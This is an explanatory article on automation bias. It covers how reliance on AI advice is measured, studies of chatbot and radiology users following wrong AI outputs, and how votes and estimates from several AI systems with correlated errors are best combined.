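# Automation bias when people judge and combine the outputs of several AI systems

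## What is automation bias, and how is reliance on AI advice measured?

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for themselves, so that they adopt the system's errors. Psychologists began studying it in the 1990s, in pilots and other operators of automated equipment. It can now affect anyone who asks an AI system a question, including the growing number of people who ask several systems the same question at once.

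In a task from *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), online participants read a short profile of an American from around 1994 (age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and a few other facts) and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Three AI advisers, each right on 70% of the test cases, then supplied an answer and a short explanation. If two advisers answer "above" and one answers "below", a participant who settles on "above" may be using the evidence sensibly, may be relying on the advisers instead of reading the profile, or may have thought "above" all along and learned nothing from the advice. The final answer is the same in each case, and researchers have had to design their measures of reliance around that difficulty.

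### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias has two classic forms. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, either without checking it or despite contradictory information.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in a cockpit simulation published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the details of what is almost certainly the same experiment. Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges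 and the map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, and on six others it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted.

Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, or about 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six false directives (65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a press account of the published paper, has the same three percentages. (One sentence in Skitka's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%. That does not fit her own average, which implies 59%.)

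The omission figure is the stronger evidence because it has a control group, which had the same events and gauges but no aid. The 65% has no such comparison, because students without the aid received no false directives to obey. But aided students responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for unaided students, so a tool can induce automation bias and still be worth having.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability, so blind faith does not explain their errors well. They guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its directives were correct, when the true figure was 94% for both. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map.

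That finding brings automation bias close to complacency, in which an operator checks an automated system too seldom. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found complacency in experts as well as novices when manual tasks competed with the automated one for the operator's attention, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Automation bias, by contrast, concerns how people respond to a recommendation or to the absence of one. A student who misses a gauge because she is busy with the joystick and relies on the aid to warn her shows both, so Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single model of the two, based on attention.

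*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the system without consulting readily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, they know of the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. Only the weak form resembles complacency. Skitka's flight experiment could not distinguish the two, because students who obeyed a false directive might or might not have looked at the gauge. She later ran studies with written scenarios to tell the two forms apart.

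Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. These terms describe outcomes, whereas automation bias describes one way of reaching them. A doctor who examines a scan carefully and still accepts a wrong AI reading has over-relied without automation bias, while a doctor who accepts a correct reading without checking it shows the bias even though the outcome is right. However, the term is used loosely. For example, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations.

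### How several answers reach one person

Skitka's students had a single aid. Several outputs can reach a person in at least five forms.

- In a panel, two or more AI advisers answer the same question and their answers appear separately, as in the income task. Commercial workspaces already send one prompt to several language models and display the replies side by side.
- A main AI adviser can come with a second opinion, a further answer beside its recommendation. Experiments of this type usually ask how the further answer changes reliance on the main one.
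- A user can draw repeated samples from one model by asking the same question again. The answers vary because the model generates text partly at random.
- One system can display its component judgements. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, gave participants an AI assessment of used-car prices that combined photographs with technical specifications, and let some of them see what each source suggested on its own.
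- Separate systems can do separate jobs, as when one operator supervises an engine monitor and a navigation system. Their outputs answer different questions, so nobody can average them or put them to a vote. They compete for the operator's attention instead.

The form affects how informative an extra answer is. Two matching samples from one model share that model's flaws, so the second adds less than a match from an unrelated system would. Error correlation is the degree to which AI systems make the same mistakes on the same cases, and a side-by-side display does not reveal it. Even the advisers in the income task were related, since Tsuchiya and Baba drew them from one random forest (a collection of simple decision-making programs) trained on a single set of 500 cases.

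A person with several answers can also go wrong in more ways than a person with one. One is selection bias, which here means choosing an answer for something other than accuracy, such as fluent wording or agreement with one's own view. (Statisticians use the same term for unrepresentative samples.) Another is averaging errors, which arise mainly with numbers. People include an estimate they should have thrown out, or rely on a single estimate when the average would have been closer. Some people also put off or abandon the judgement when the answers conflict, as with two votes for "above" and one for "below", even when a decision is due.

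### The judge-advisor design

Much early research asked people how far they trusted a system, but trust is an attitude and can differ from reliance, which is a behaviour. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a display showed a false engine-fire warning. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, yet on a questionnaire afterwards they stated that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

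Researchers measure reliance by observing what people do, most often with a judge-advisor design, a method from the study of human advice in which a person answers, sees advice, and answers again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) explain in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that the first answer is necessary because a person whose final decision matches the AI's answer might have reached the same conclusion alone.

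On a yes-or-no question the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the AI agrees with the person's first answer, because nobody can then observe whether the person relied on it. The other four yield the main measures, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives explicit formulas:

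- Switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer ÷ all cases of initial disagreement.
- Correct switching rate (RAIR, for "relative AI reliance") = switches to a right AI answer ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong and the AI right.
- Correct retention rate (RSR, for "relative self-reliance") = cases in which the person kept a right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was right and the AI wrong.

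The switch fraction measures how often people switch to the AI's answer, whether or not they should. RAIR and RSR also account for who was right. A person who scores 1 on both follows the AI in every disagreement where the AI is right and in none where the person is right. A low RAIR indicates under-reliance, and a low RSR indicates over-reliance.

For numerical answers the usual measure is weight of advice:

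Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who values a car at $10,000, sees an AI estimate of $14,000 and settles on $11,000 has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight is 0.25. Like the switch fraction, the weight doesn't measure whether the advice was good. It can also be misleadingly large when the advice is close to the first answer. Someone whose first answer is one dollar from the advice and who moves three dollars in that direction gets a weight of 3.

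Researchers trim such values, which affects the result. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment with two AI advisers, an "enterprise" system and a "personal" one. When participants saw only the personal AI, its weight of advice was 0.41, after the researchers dropped cases with a gap of under five units and limited every ratio to between 0 and 1. A statistical model fitted to the single-adviser rounds gave the same adviser a weight of 0.55. When participants saw both AI forecasts together, one ratio could no longer describe the outcome, and the fitted weights were 0.37 for the enterprise AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for the participant's own first forecast.

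The gap between 0.41 and 0.55 in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* shows why weights should not be compared across experiments that calculate them differently.

### Why accuracy hides reliance

Suppose a person and an AI adviser disagree in 30 cases. In 20 of them the person is wrong and the AI is right, and the person switches to the AI's answer in 12, so relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 12/20, or 0.60. In the other 10 the person is right and the AI is wrong, and the person keeps their original answer in 4, so relative self-reliance (RSR) is 4/10, or 0.40. Switching corrects 12 answers and makes 6 wrong, so the person goes from 10 correct answers to 16.

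The advice improved the person's accuracy, but they switched to the AI's answer in 12 of the 20 cases where it was right and 6 of the 10 where it was wrong, which is 60% both times. Switching at random 60% of the time would have done as well on average. The gain came entirely from the AI being right more often than the person in these disagreements, and someone who followed it every time would have finished with 20 correct answers.

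Two other imaginary people reach the same total by different routes:

| | Correct switches (of 20) | Correct retentions (of 10) | RAIR | RSR | Switch fraction | Right at the end (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper | 12 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 16 |
| Sceptic | 6 | 10 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 16 |
| Follower | 16 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 16 |

The differences between these habits become clear when the AI gets worse. If the AI is right in only 10 of the 30 disagreements and the person in 20, and everyone keeps the same habits, the sceptic goes from 20 right answers to 23. The coin-flipper drops to 14 and the follower to 8. Real people might trust a worse system less, but only if they noticed it was worse.

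Conversely, the amount of reliance is a poor guide to accuracy. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, consider ten yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right in seven. A person who follows seven of its ten recommendations can be anywhere from 40% to 100% correct, depending on which seven they follow. They therefore object to judging an explanation or a new interface by accuracy alone, since either may raise accuracy merely by making people follow the AI more often.

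Studies differ in which measures they report. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 16 reported accuracy, 10 reported RAIR and 9 reported RSR. They had already excluded studies without an objective measure of appropriate reliance, so such measures are probably less common in the wider literature. Researchers also disagree about how to count cases in which a person starts with a wrong answer, the AI gives the same answer and the person keeps it. An older convention counts these as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues leave them out. Their reason is sound, but it means RAIR and RSR don't capture cases in which someone had doubts about a wrong answer and stopped checking once the AI confirmed it.

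Reliance is harder to measure when a panel of AI systems gives the advice. When three advisers split two to one on a yes-or-no question, the participant's first answer always matches at least one of them. The researcher has to decide whether "the advice" is the majority answer, the main adviser's answer or each answer in turn, and this choice can change the RAIR calculated from the same behaviour.

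The judge-advisor design also differs from ordinary use because people must answer before they see the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real decisions people make no independent judgement before seeing the AI's output, and that people may cling to a first guess once they have made it. Answering first is also a mild form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can see or accept AI advice, so over-reliance may be lower in these experiments than among people who read the AI's answer first. The choice of participants is another limitation, since 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks in which they had no expertise and little at stake.

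## How readily do people follow a single AI system?

The effect of a panel of AI advisers on people's errors depends on how people treat a single adviser, and the evidence on that looks contradictory. In one set of experiments, people who consulted a chatbot followed its wrong answers about four times in five. In another, radiologists gave too little weight to an AI that was more accurate than most of them. Much of the apparent contradiction arises because the researchers measured different things.

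### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with handing a tool one part of a job, as when someone uses a calculator. In their first experiment, 359 people each solved seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. (In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents. It costs 5.)

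Of the 359 people, 121 worked alone. The other 238 had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) beside each puzzle and could use or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short rationale.

A chatbot was available to 238 participants but not to the other 121. Those who had it consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8%.

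Participants chose whether to consult the chatbot, so the 79.8% figure can't be generalised to people who see an AI answer they did not ask for. Participants may have turned to the chatbot mostly when they were stuck. Those who trusted AI more used the chatbot more, and those who enjoy effortful thinking used it less.

The study also didn't record participants' own answers before they saw the chatbot's, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. Some participants who seemed to follow the chatbot may therefore have already agreed with it.

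The accuracy comparison is more reliable, because Shaw and Nave randomly assigned both access to the chatbot and whether its answers were right. People without access solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Both of these figures include puzzles on which they never opened it.

When people followed the chatbot's wrong answers, they would probably have been wrong about two-thirds of the time anyway. This rough estimate assumes that the chatbot made no difference when people did not consult it. The whole 14.3-point fall in accuracy then came from the 52.8% of puzzles on which they consulted it and it gave a wrong answer, so accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 percentage points. People followed the wrong answer on about 80% of them, so following it probably caused the error in about a third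 of those cases (27 out of 80), which is still a large effect for one adviser.

Shaw and Nave then ran two more experiments. One gave some participants a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. The other paid some participants for right answers ($0.20 each and entry into a $20 lottery) and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

| Condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
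|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Without pay or feedback, people followed wrong answers almost as often as right ones. With both, they were more selective, though they still followed more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of pay from the effect of feedback.

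Access to the chatbot also raised confidence. In the first experiment, people with access rated their confidence at an average of 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people without it. Those with access who had more wrong-answer puzzles were not reliably less confident.

These results are stronger evidence of over-reliance than of surrender. Shaw and Nave infer a lack of scrutiny because participants' accuracy rose and fell with the chatbot's, but people who read a wrong rationale carefully and found it convincing would have produced the same data. Participants also had good reason to expect right answers, since ChatGPT normally gets far more than half of such puzzles right. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best policy.

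### When an AI misses a cancer

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the same tendency in experts. It is a conference abstract of a study that the journal *Radiology* published in July 2026. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they judged the same cases with a commercial AI that marked suspicious regions and scored each from 10 to 100.

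The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. It had missed a cancer in 14 cases (false negatives) and marked something on the mammogram of a woman without cancer in another 14 (false positives). It was right about the other 32, 26 of which were cancers.

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader catches, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that a reader correctly clears. Readers' performance is therefore measured only by sensitivity on the AI's false-negative cases, which all contain a cancer, and only by specificity on its false-positive cases, which are all healthy.

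- On the AI's false negatives, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. In cases, that is a fall from 10 of the 14 cancers to between 5 and 6.
- On the AI's false positives, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, or from 3 of the 14 healthy cases to between 5 and 6.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that both differences were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.002 and 0.004. The AI's misses therefore made the readers perform worse, while its false alarms coincided with an improvement.

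The improvement is odd, because readers who deferred to false alarms should have cleared fewer healthy women. The scores may have reassured readers. A mark counted as a false positive if it scored 10 or more, but a reader already worried about a region might relax on seeing that the AI scored it only 10 or 35. AuntMinnie describes a normal mammogram with marks scored at 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged it without AI, and two did with AI.

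Alternatively, the readers may have become less willing to flag anything by the time they saw the cases again in the AI round, which always came second. Fewer flags would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Having half the readers start with the AI could have ruled this out.

Eye-tracking gives some support to the idea that the AI changed how the readers searched. On cancers that the AI had missed, their eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it, a small but reliable difference (p = 0.03). On false-positive cases, each pause was slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds against 0.56. (AuntMinnie attaches this second result to the false negatives, but the abstract and the researchers' own words in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) place it with the false positives.) These changes seem too small to explain all of the 32-point fall in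 sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at a lesion and then dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, so the study doesn't estimate how many cancers readers would miss in a clinic. AI can help readers in studies with a more ordinary mix of cases. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support and spent more of their viewing time on suspicious areas. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane also describes a paper in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists. *Radiology* published that paper a week after the study by Taib and colleagues.

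A more basic reason for caution about the fall from 71% to 39% is that anyone who gives an AI any weight will tend to do worse on cases chosen because the AI missed something, even a reader who gives it exactly the weight it deserves. To tell whether people rely on an AI too much or too little, researchers need a standard for how much people should rely on it.

### Comparing radiologists with a Bayesian benchmark

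Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, built such a standard for chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the 180 radiologists in the first version and 78% of the 227 in the August 2026 version.

The radiologists judged historical cases from Stanford's hospitals. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's probability for each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI's probabilities were based only on the X-ray. For each disease, the radiologists gave a probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

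Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' judgements on average, but seeing the AI's probabilities did not, even though the radiologists moved their own probabilities towards the AI's. When they saw the AI's probabilities, their judgements improved if the AI was confident and got worse if it was uncertain.

Someone who combined the information correctly would not have been harmed in this way, because extra information is at worst useless when weighed properly. The Bayesian benchmark describes how this ideal person combines information in three steps.

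1. Start with the radiologist's own probability after she has read the case, and express it as odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.
2. Work out how strongly the AI's score favours disease. Among patients who look like this one to the radiologist, how many times more common is such a score in those with the disease than in those without it? This number is the likelihood ratio.
3. Multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio and convert the result back into a probability.

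The phrase "among patients who look like this one to the radiologist" matters because the radiologist and the AI have looked at the same X-ray and may both have reacted to the same faint shadow. Suppose that, across all patients, a certain AI score is three times as common in those with the disease. Among patients in whom she has already noticed such a shadow, the score might be only 1.5 times as common in those with the disease. The correct odds are then 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, a probability of 27%.

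Agarwal and colleagues allow for two departures from this ideal. In logarithms, their model is:

log(radiologist's final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's score) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

For the ideal person, b and d both equal 1. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist underweights the AI relative to her own information, which they call automation neglect. If b is larger than d, she overweights it, which they call automation bias. Their definition concerns only the weights, not whether she failed to check. She can also depart from the ideal by using the wrong likelihood ratio, the 3 that applies to all patients instead of the 1.5 that applies to patients like this one. She then treats the AI's score as if it were independent of what she has already seen.

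These invented numbers show what each error does, taking b = 0.5 for underweighting and leaving d at 1:

| Radiologist | Factor applied to her odds | Final odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combines correctly | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% |
| Underweights the AI | √1.5 ≈ 1.22 | 0.31 | 23% |
| Ignores the overlap | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Makes both errors | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 0.43 | 30% |

A radiologist who only underweights the AI adjusts her estimate in the right direction but not far enough, so the AI still helps her, though less than it could. A radiologist who ignores the overlap can adjust too far. If follow-up should be ordered whenever the probability exceeds 29%, a radiologist who makes both errors orders it unnecessarily for this patient, even though she gives the AI only half its proper weight.

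To apply the benchmark to real cases, Agarwal and colleagues needed each radiologist's judgement of the same patient with and without AI. Some radiologists judged every patient in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between encounters. Others judged fifty patients without AI and then judged them again with it. The researchers used the unaided judgements and the AI's scores to estimate the correct probability for each case, then compared that estimate with what the radiologists reported after seeing the AI's scores.

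In the best-fitting model, the radiologists both underweighted the AI relative to their own information and mistakenly treated its predictions as independent of that information. Scepticism about this AI does not fully explain their behaviour, since only 16% of participants thought it was inaccurate. The researchers do not settle whether the radiologists combined the information badly or misunderstood how the AI worked.

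They conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, a hospital should usually give a case to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist who sees the AI's output. Similarly, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

The benchmark also resolves the apparent conflict with the mammography study. Taib and colleagues measured the harm done when the AI was wrong, while Agarwal and colleagues measured the weight radiologists gave the AI across all cases, whether it was right or wrong. The same person can give an AI too little weight overall and still miss cancers because of its errors. The form of the advice may also matter, because a probability indicates the AI's confidence, while a missing mark on a mammogram doesn't.

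### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists had disagreed about the direction of people's errors before either of these studies. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named one position algorithm aversion. Their participants watched a statistical model, a person, both or neither make forecasts, and then chose whether the model's or the person's forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. In 2018 the same researchers reported that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Agarwal and colleagues relate their finding of automation neglect to this work.

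In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore argued for the opposite position, algorithm appreciation. In a judge-advisor design with numerical estimates, they gave participants the same advice under different labels. Participants moved their estimates further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from people.

The two positions are less opposed than they sound. Logg and her colleagues compared advice from an algorithm with advice from people. People tend to underweight advice from others, so someone can give an algorithm more weight than a human adviser and still less than it deserves. Four conditions appear to explain much of the remaining difference.

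**Having seen the system err.** Dietvorst's participants had seen the model's mistakes, while Logg's generally had no record of the algorithm's performance. Seeing a run of successes can make people follow a system more readily. In an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists were far less accurate when the suggestion was wrong.

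However, people who see an AI system make errors don't always follow it less overall. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants who received pay and feedback rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers and also accepted more of its right ones. If they had become averse to the chatbot in general, they would have accepted fewer of its right answers too. The results may differ from Dietvorst's because Shaw and Nave's participants could judge each puzzle for themselves, whereas Dietvorst's had to commit to one forecaster for a whole series.

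Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann reported in 2019 that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, such as recommending a joke, than for tasks that seem objective. Shaw and Nave's experiments used puzzles with one right answer, the kind of objective task on which a high rate of following is least surprising.

**Expertise.** In Dratsch's experiment, experience only partly protected readers from wrong AI suggestions, which reduced the share of correctly rated mammograms from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* similarly reports that deliberately wrong AI estimates of cancer risk reduced the accuracy of early-stage radiology residents, while that of advanced residents stayed stable. But expertise can also make people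 reject good advice. In one of Logg's experiments, national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

The evidence is weakest on the effect of stakes, because most of these experiments put nobody at risk. Shaw and Nave offered small bonuses combined with feedback. The radiologists in the other experiments judged historical or simulated cases, and even in those cases, how often they follow bad advice varies considerably. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, readers followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in only around a third of cases.

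In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham and two co-authors (2026) studied radiologists who used AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. When a radiologist had overridden the AI to diagnose a clot and the patient was scanned again within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed on 54% of the later scans that there was no clot. Some of those overrides may have been mistakes, in which case the radiologist relied too little on the AI in a decision that affected the patient's treatment. But treatment can also clear a real clot within a month, and patients who have a second scan may differ from those who don't, so the 54% is not an error rate.

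## How should several AI answers be combined?

Agarwal and colleagues calculated how much weight an AI deserved, which let them show that radiologists gave it too little. Judging how well people use a panel of AIs requires a similar standard, based on what someone should conclude from a given set of answers if she knows how accurate the advisers are and how often they make the same mistakes. This is easy to calculate when advisers err independently, but current language models do not, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they did.

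### Votes on a yes-or-no question

Suppose a question has two possible answers, both equally likely beforehand, and each adviser is right 70% of the time and errs independently. The majority of three advisers is then right 78.4% of the time, which is the chance that all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). The majority of five is right 83.7% of the time. By Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), the majority's accuracy keeps rising towards 100% as more independent advisers join, provided each is better than chance.

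These percentages average over every vote the panel could produce, but a user sees only one. To weigh that vote, the user can count each adviser's answer as 7-to-3 evidence in its favor. In the income task, the user starts with even odds of "above", then multiplies them by 7/3 for each adviser that answers "above" and by 3/7 for each that answers "below". Opposing votes cancel, so the final odds depend only on the difference between the two vote counts.

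| Vote | Odds that the majority is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2–1 or 3–2 | 7 to 3 | 70% |
| 3–0 or 4–1 | 343 to 27 | 93% |
| 5–0 | 16,807 to 243 | 99% |

Three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time split 2–1 in 63% of cases. In those cases, the majority answer is also right 70% of the time, so the user does no better than with a single adviser. The whole gain from 70% to 78.4% comes from the other 37% of cases, in which all three agree.

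Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that with 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 split. They also show that good panels often split. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. A split is therefore not a sign that the panel is faulty, but a narrow margin is a good reason to be less sure of the answer.

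The user's reading of the case counts as one more vote. Suppose each adviser is right 70% of the time, and the user is right 60% of the time, independently of the advisers. She thinks "below" when most of them say "above". If the advisers vote 2–1, the odds for "above" are 7/3 × 4/6, a probability of 61%. If they vote 3–0, the probability is 89%. She should go with the majority in both cases, but if she were right more than 70% of the time, she should overrule a 2–1 vote.

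The starting odds matter too. If one person in ten earned more than $50,000, a 2–1 vote for "above" would raise the probability from 10% to just 21%, assuming the advisers are equally accurate for high and low earners.

### Weighting advisers by accuracy

When accuracies differ, each adviser contributes its own odds. Multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so an adviser that is right with probability p gets this weight:

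Weight = log[p ÷ (1 − p)]

The answer with the larger total weight is more probable. In natural logarithms, an adviser that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, one at 70% has 0.85 and one at 90% has 2.20. An adviser at 50% has a weight of zero, and one below 50% has a negative weight because its answer is evidence for the opposite answer.

If one adviser is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, a plain majority is right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than the best adviser alone. Under the log-odds weights, the best adviser's weight (2.20) exceeds the other two combined (1.69), so their votes never change the decision. Their votes should still change the user's confidence in that decision, to 98% if both agree with the best adviser and 62% if both disagree.

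Setting these weights requires a track record on the same kind of question. Twenty past cases are too few to reliably distinguish an adviser that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time, and most people who compare chatbots have no record at all. Equal weights are then a reasonable default, unless there is another reason to think one system is much better.

### Averaging numerical estimates

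An estimate of a quantity, such as a car's price, has an error that can be large or small, and averaging makes some of the errors cancel. Let k estimates be equally accurate, each with an error variance of s², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of the sum consists of k variances of s² and k(k−1) covariances of rs². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

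[ks² + k(k−1)rs²] ÷ k² = s²[1 + (k−1)r] ÷ k

If the errors are independent (r = 0), the average of k estimates has variance s²/k, so averaging three estimates cuts the variance to a third. Correlation between the errors removes most of that benefit. The table gives the variance of the average as a fraction of one estimate's variance.

| Error correlation | Three estimates | Five estimates | Limit for a very large panel |
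|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Both of the higher correlations are realistic. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. The correlation was 0.59 between single answers from two different models and 0.91 between two answers from the same model. Questions with extremely large or small answers inflate such figures. Limiting their influence reduced a related correlation, between the models' average errors, from 0.83 to about 0.65.

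Larger models can be just as similar. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier work, so the comparison is loose. Some overlap is also unavoidable, since an event that nobody could foresee makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

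The variance formula describes how errors scatter around their average, but not any bias that the advisers share. If every adviser overprices cars by $1,000 on average, the mean of their estimates is also $1,000 too high on average, however many advisers there are. A shared bias also makes bracketing less common. Bracketing occurs when two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, so their errors partly cancel.

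### How often language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For every pair, they counted how often both models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
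|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. But a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

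The "chance" column assumes that a model picks at random among the wrong options. Question writers often include a tempting wrong option, so even two unrelated systems would choose the same wrong answer more often than the column shows. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

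This measure also differs from the r in the variance formula because it ignores how often two models get the same question wrong. On yes-or-no questions, only that frequency matters, since two wrong answers always match.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured that overlap directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

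k ÷ [1 + (k−1)r] = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The majority answer of the nine-judge panel was right 72% of the time. Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns predicted about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99%. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or using a more elaborate statistical method, closed at most 11% of the gap between predicted and actual accuracy. Answers were scored against the most common human reading, so some of the shared errors may be defensible interpretations.

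A crude model shows why unanimous votes lose so much value. In it, each adviser is right 70% of the time. The advisers all give the same answer to a random 40% of questions, as if they were a single system, and answer the rest independently. The correlation between their errors is then 0.4.

| Vote | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–1 or 3–2 | 70% | 70% |
| 3–0 | 93% | 78% |
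| 4–1 | 93% | 93% |
| 5–0 | 99% | 76% |

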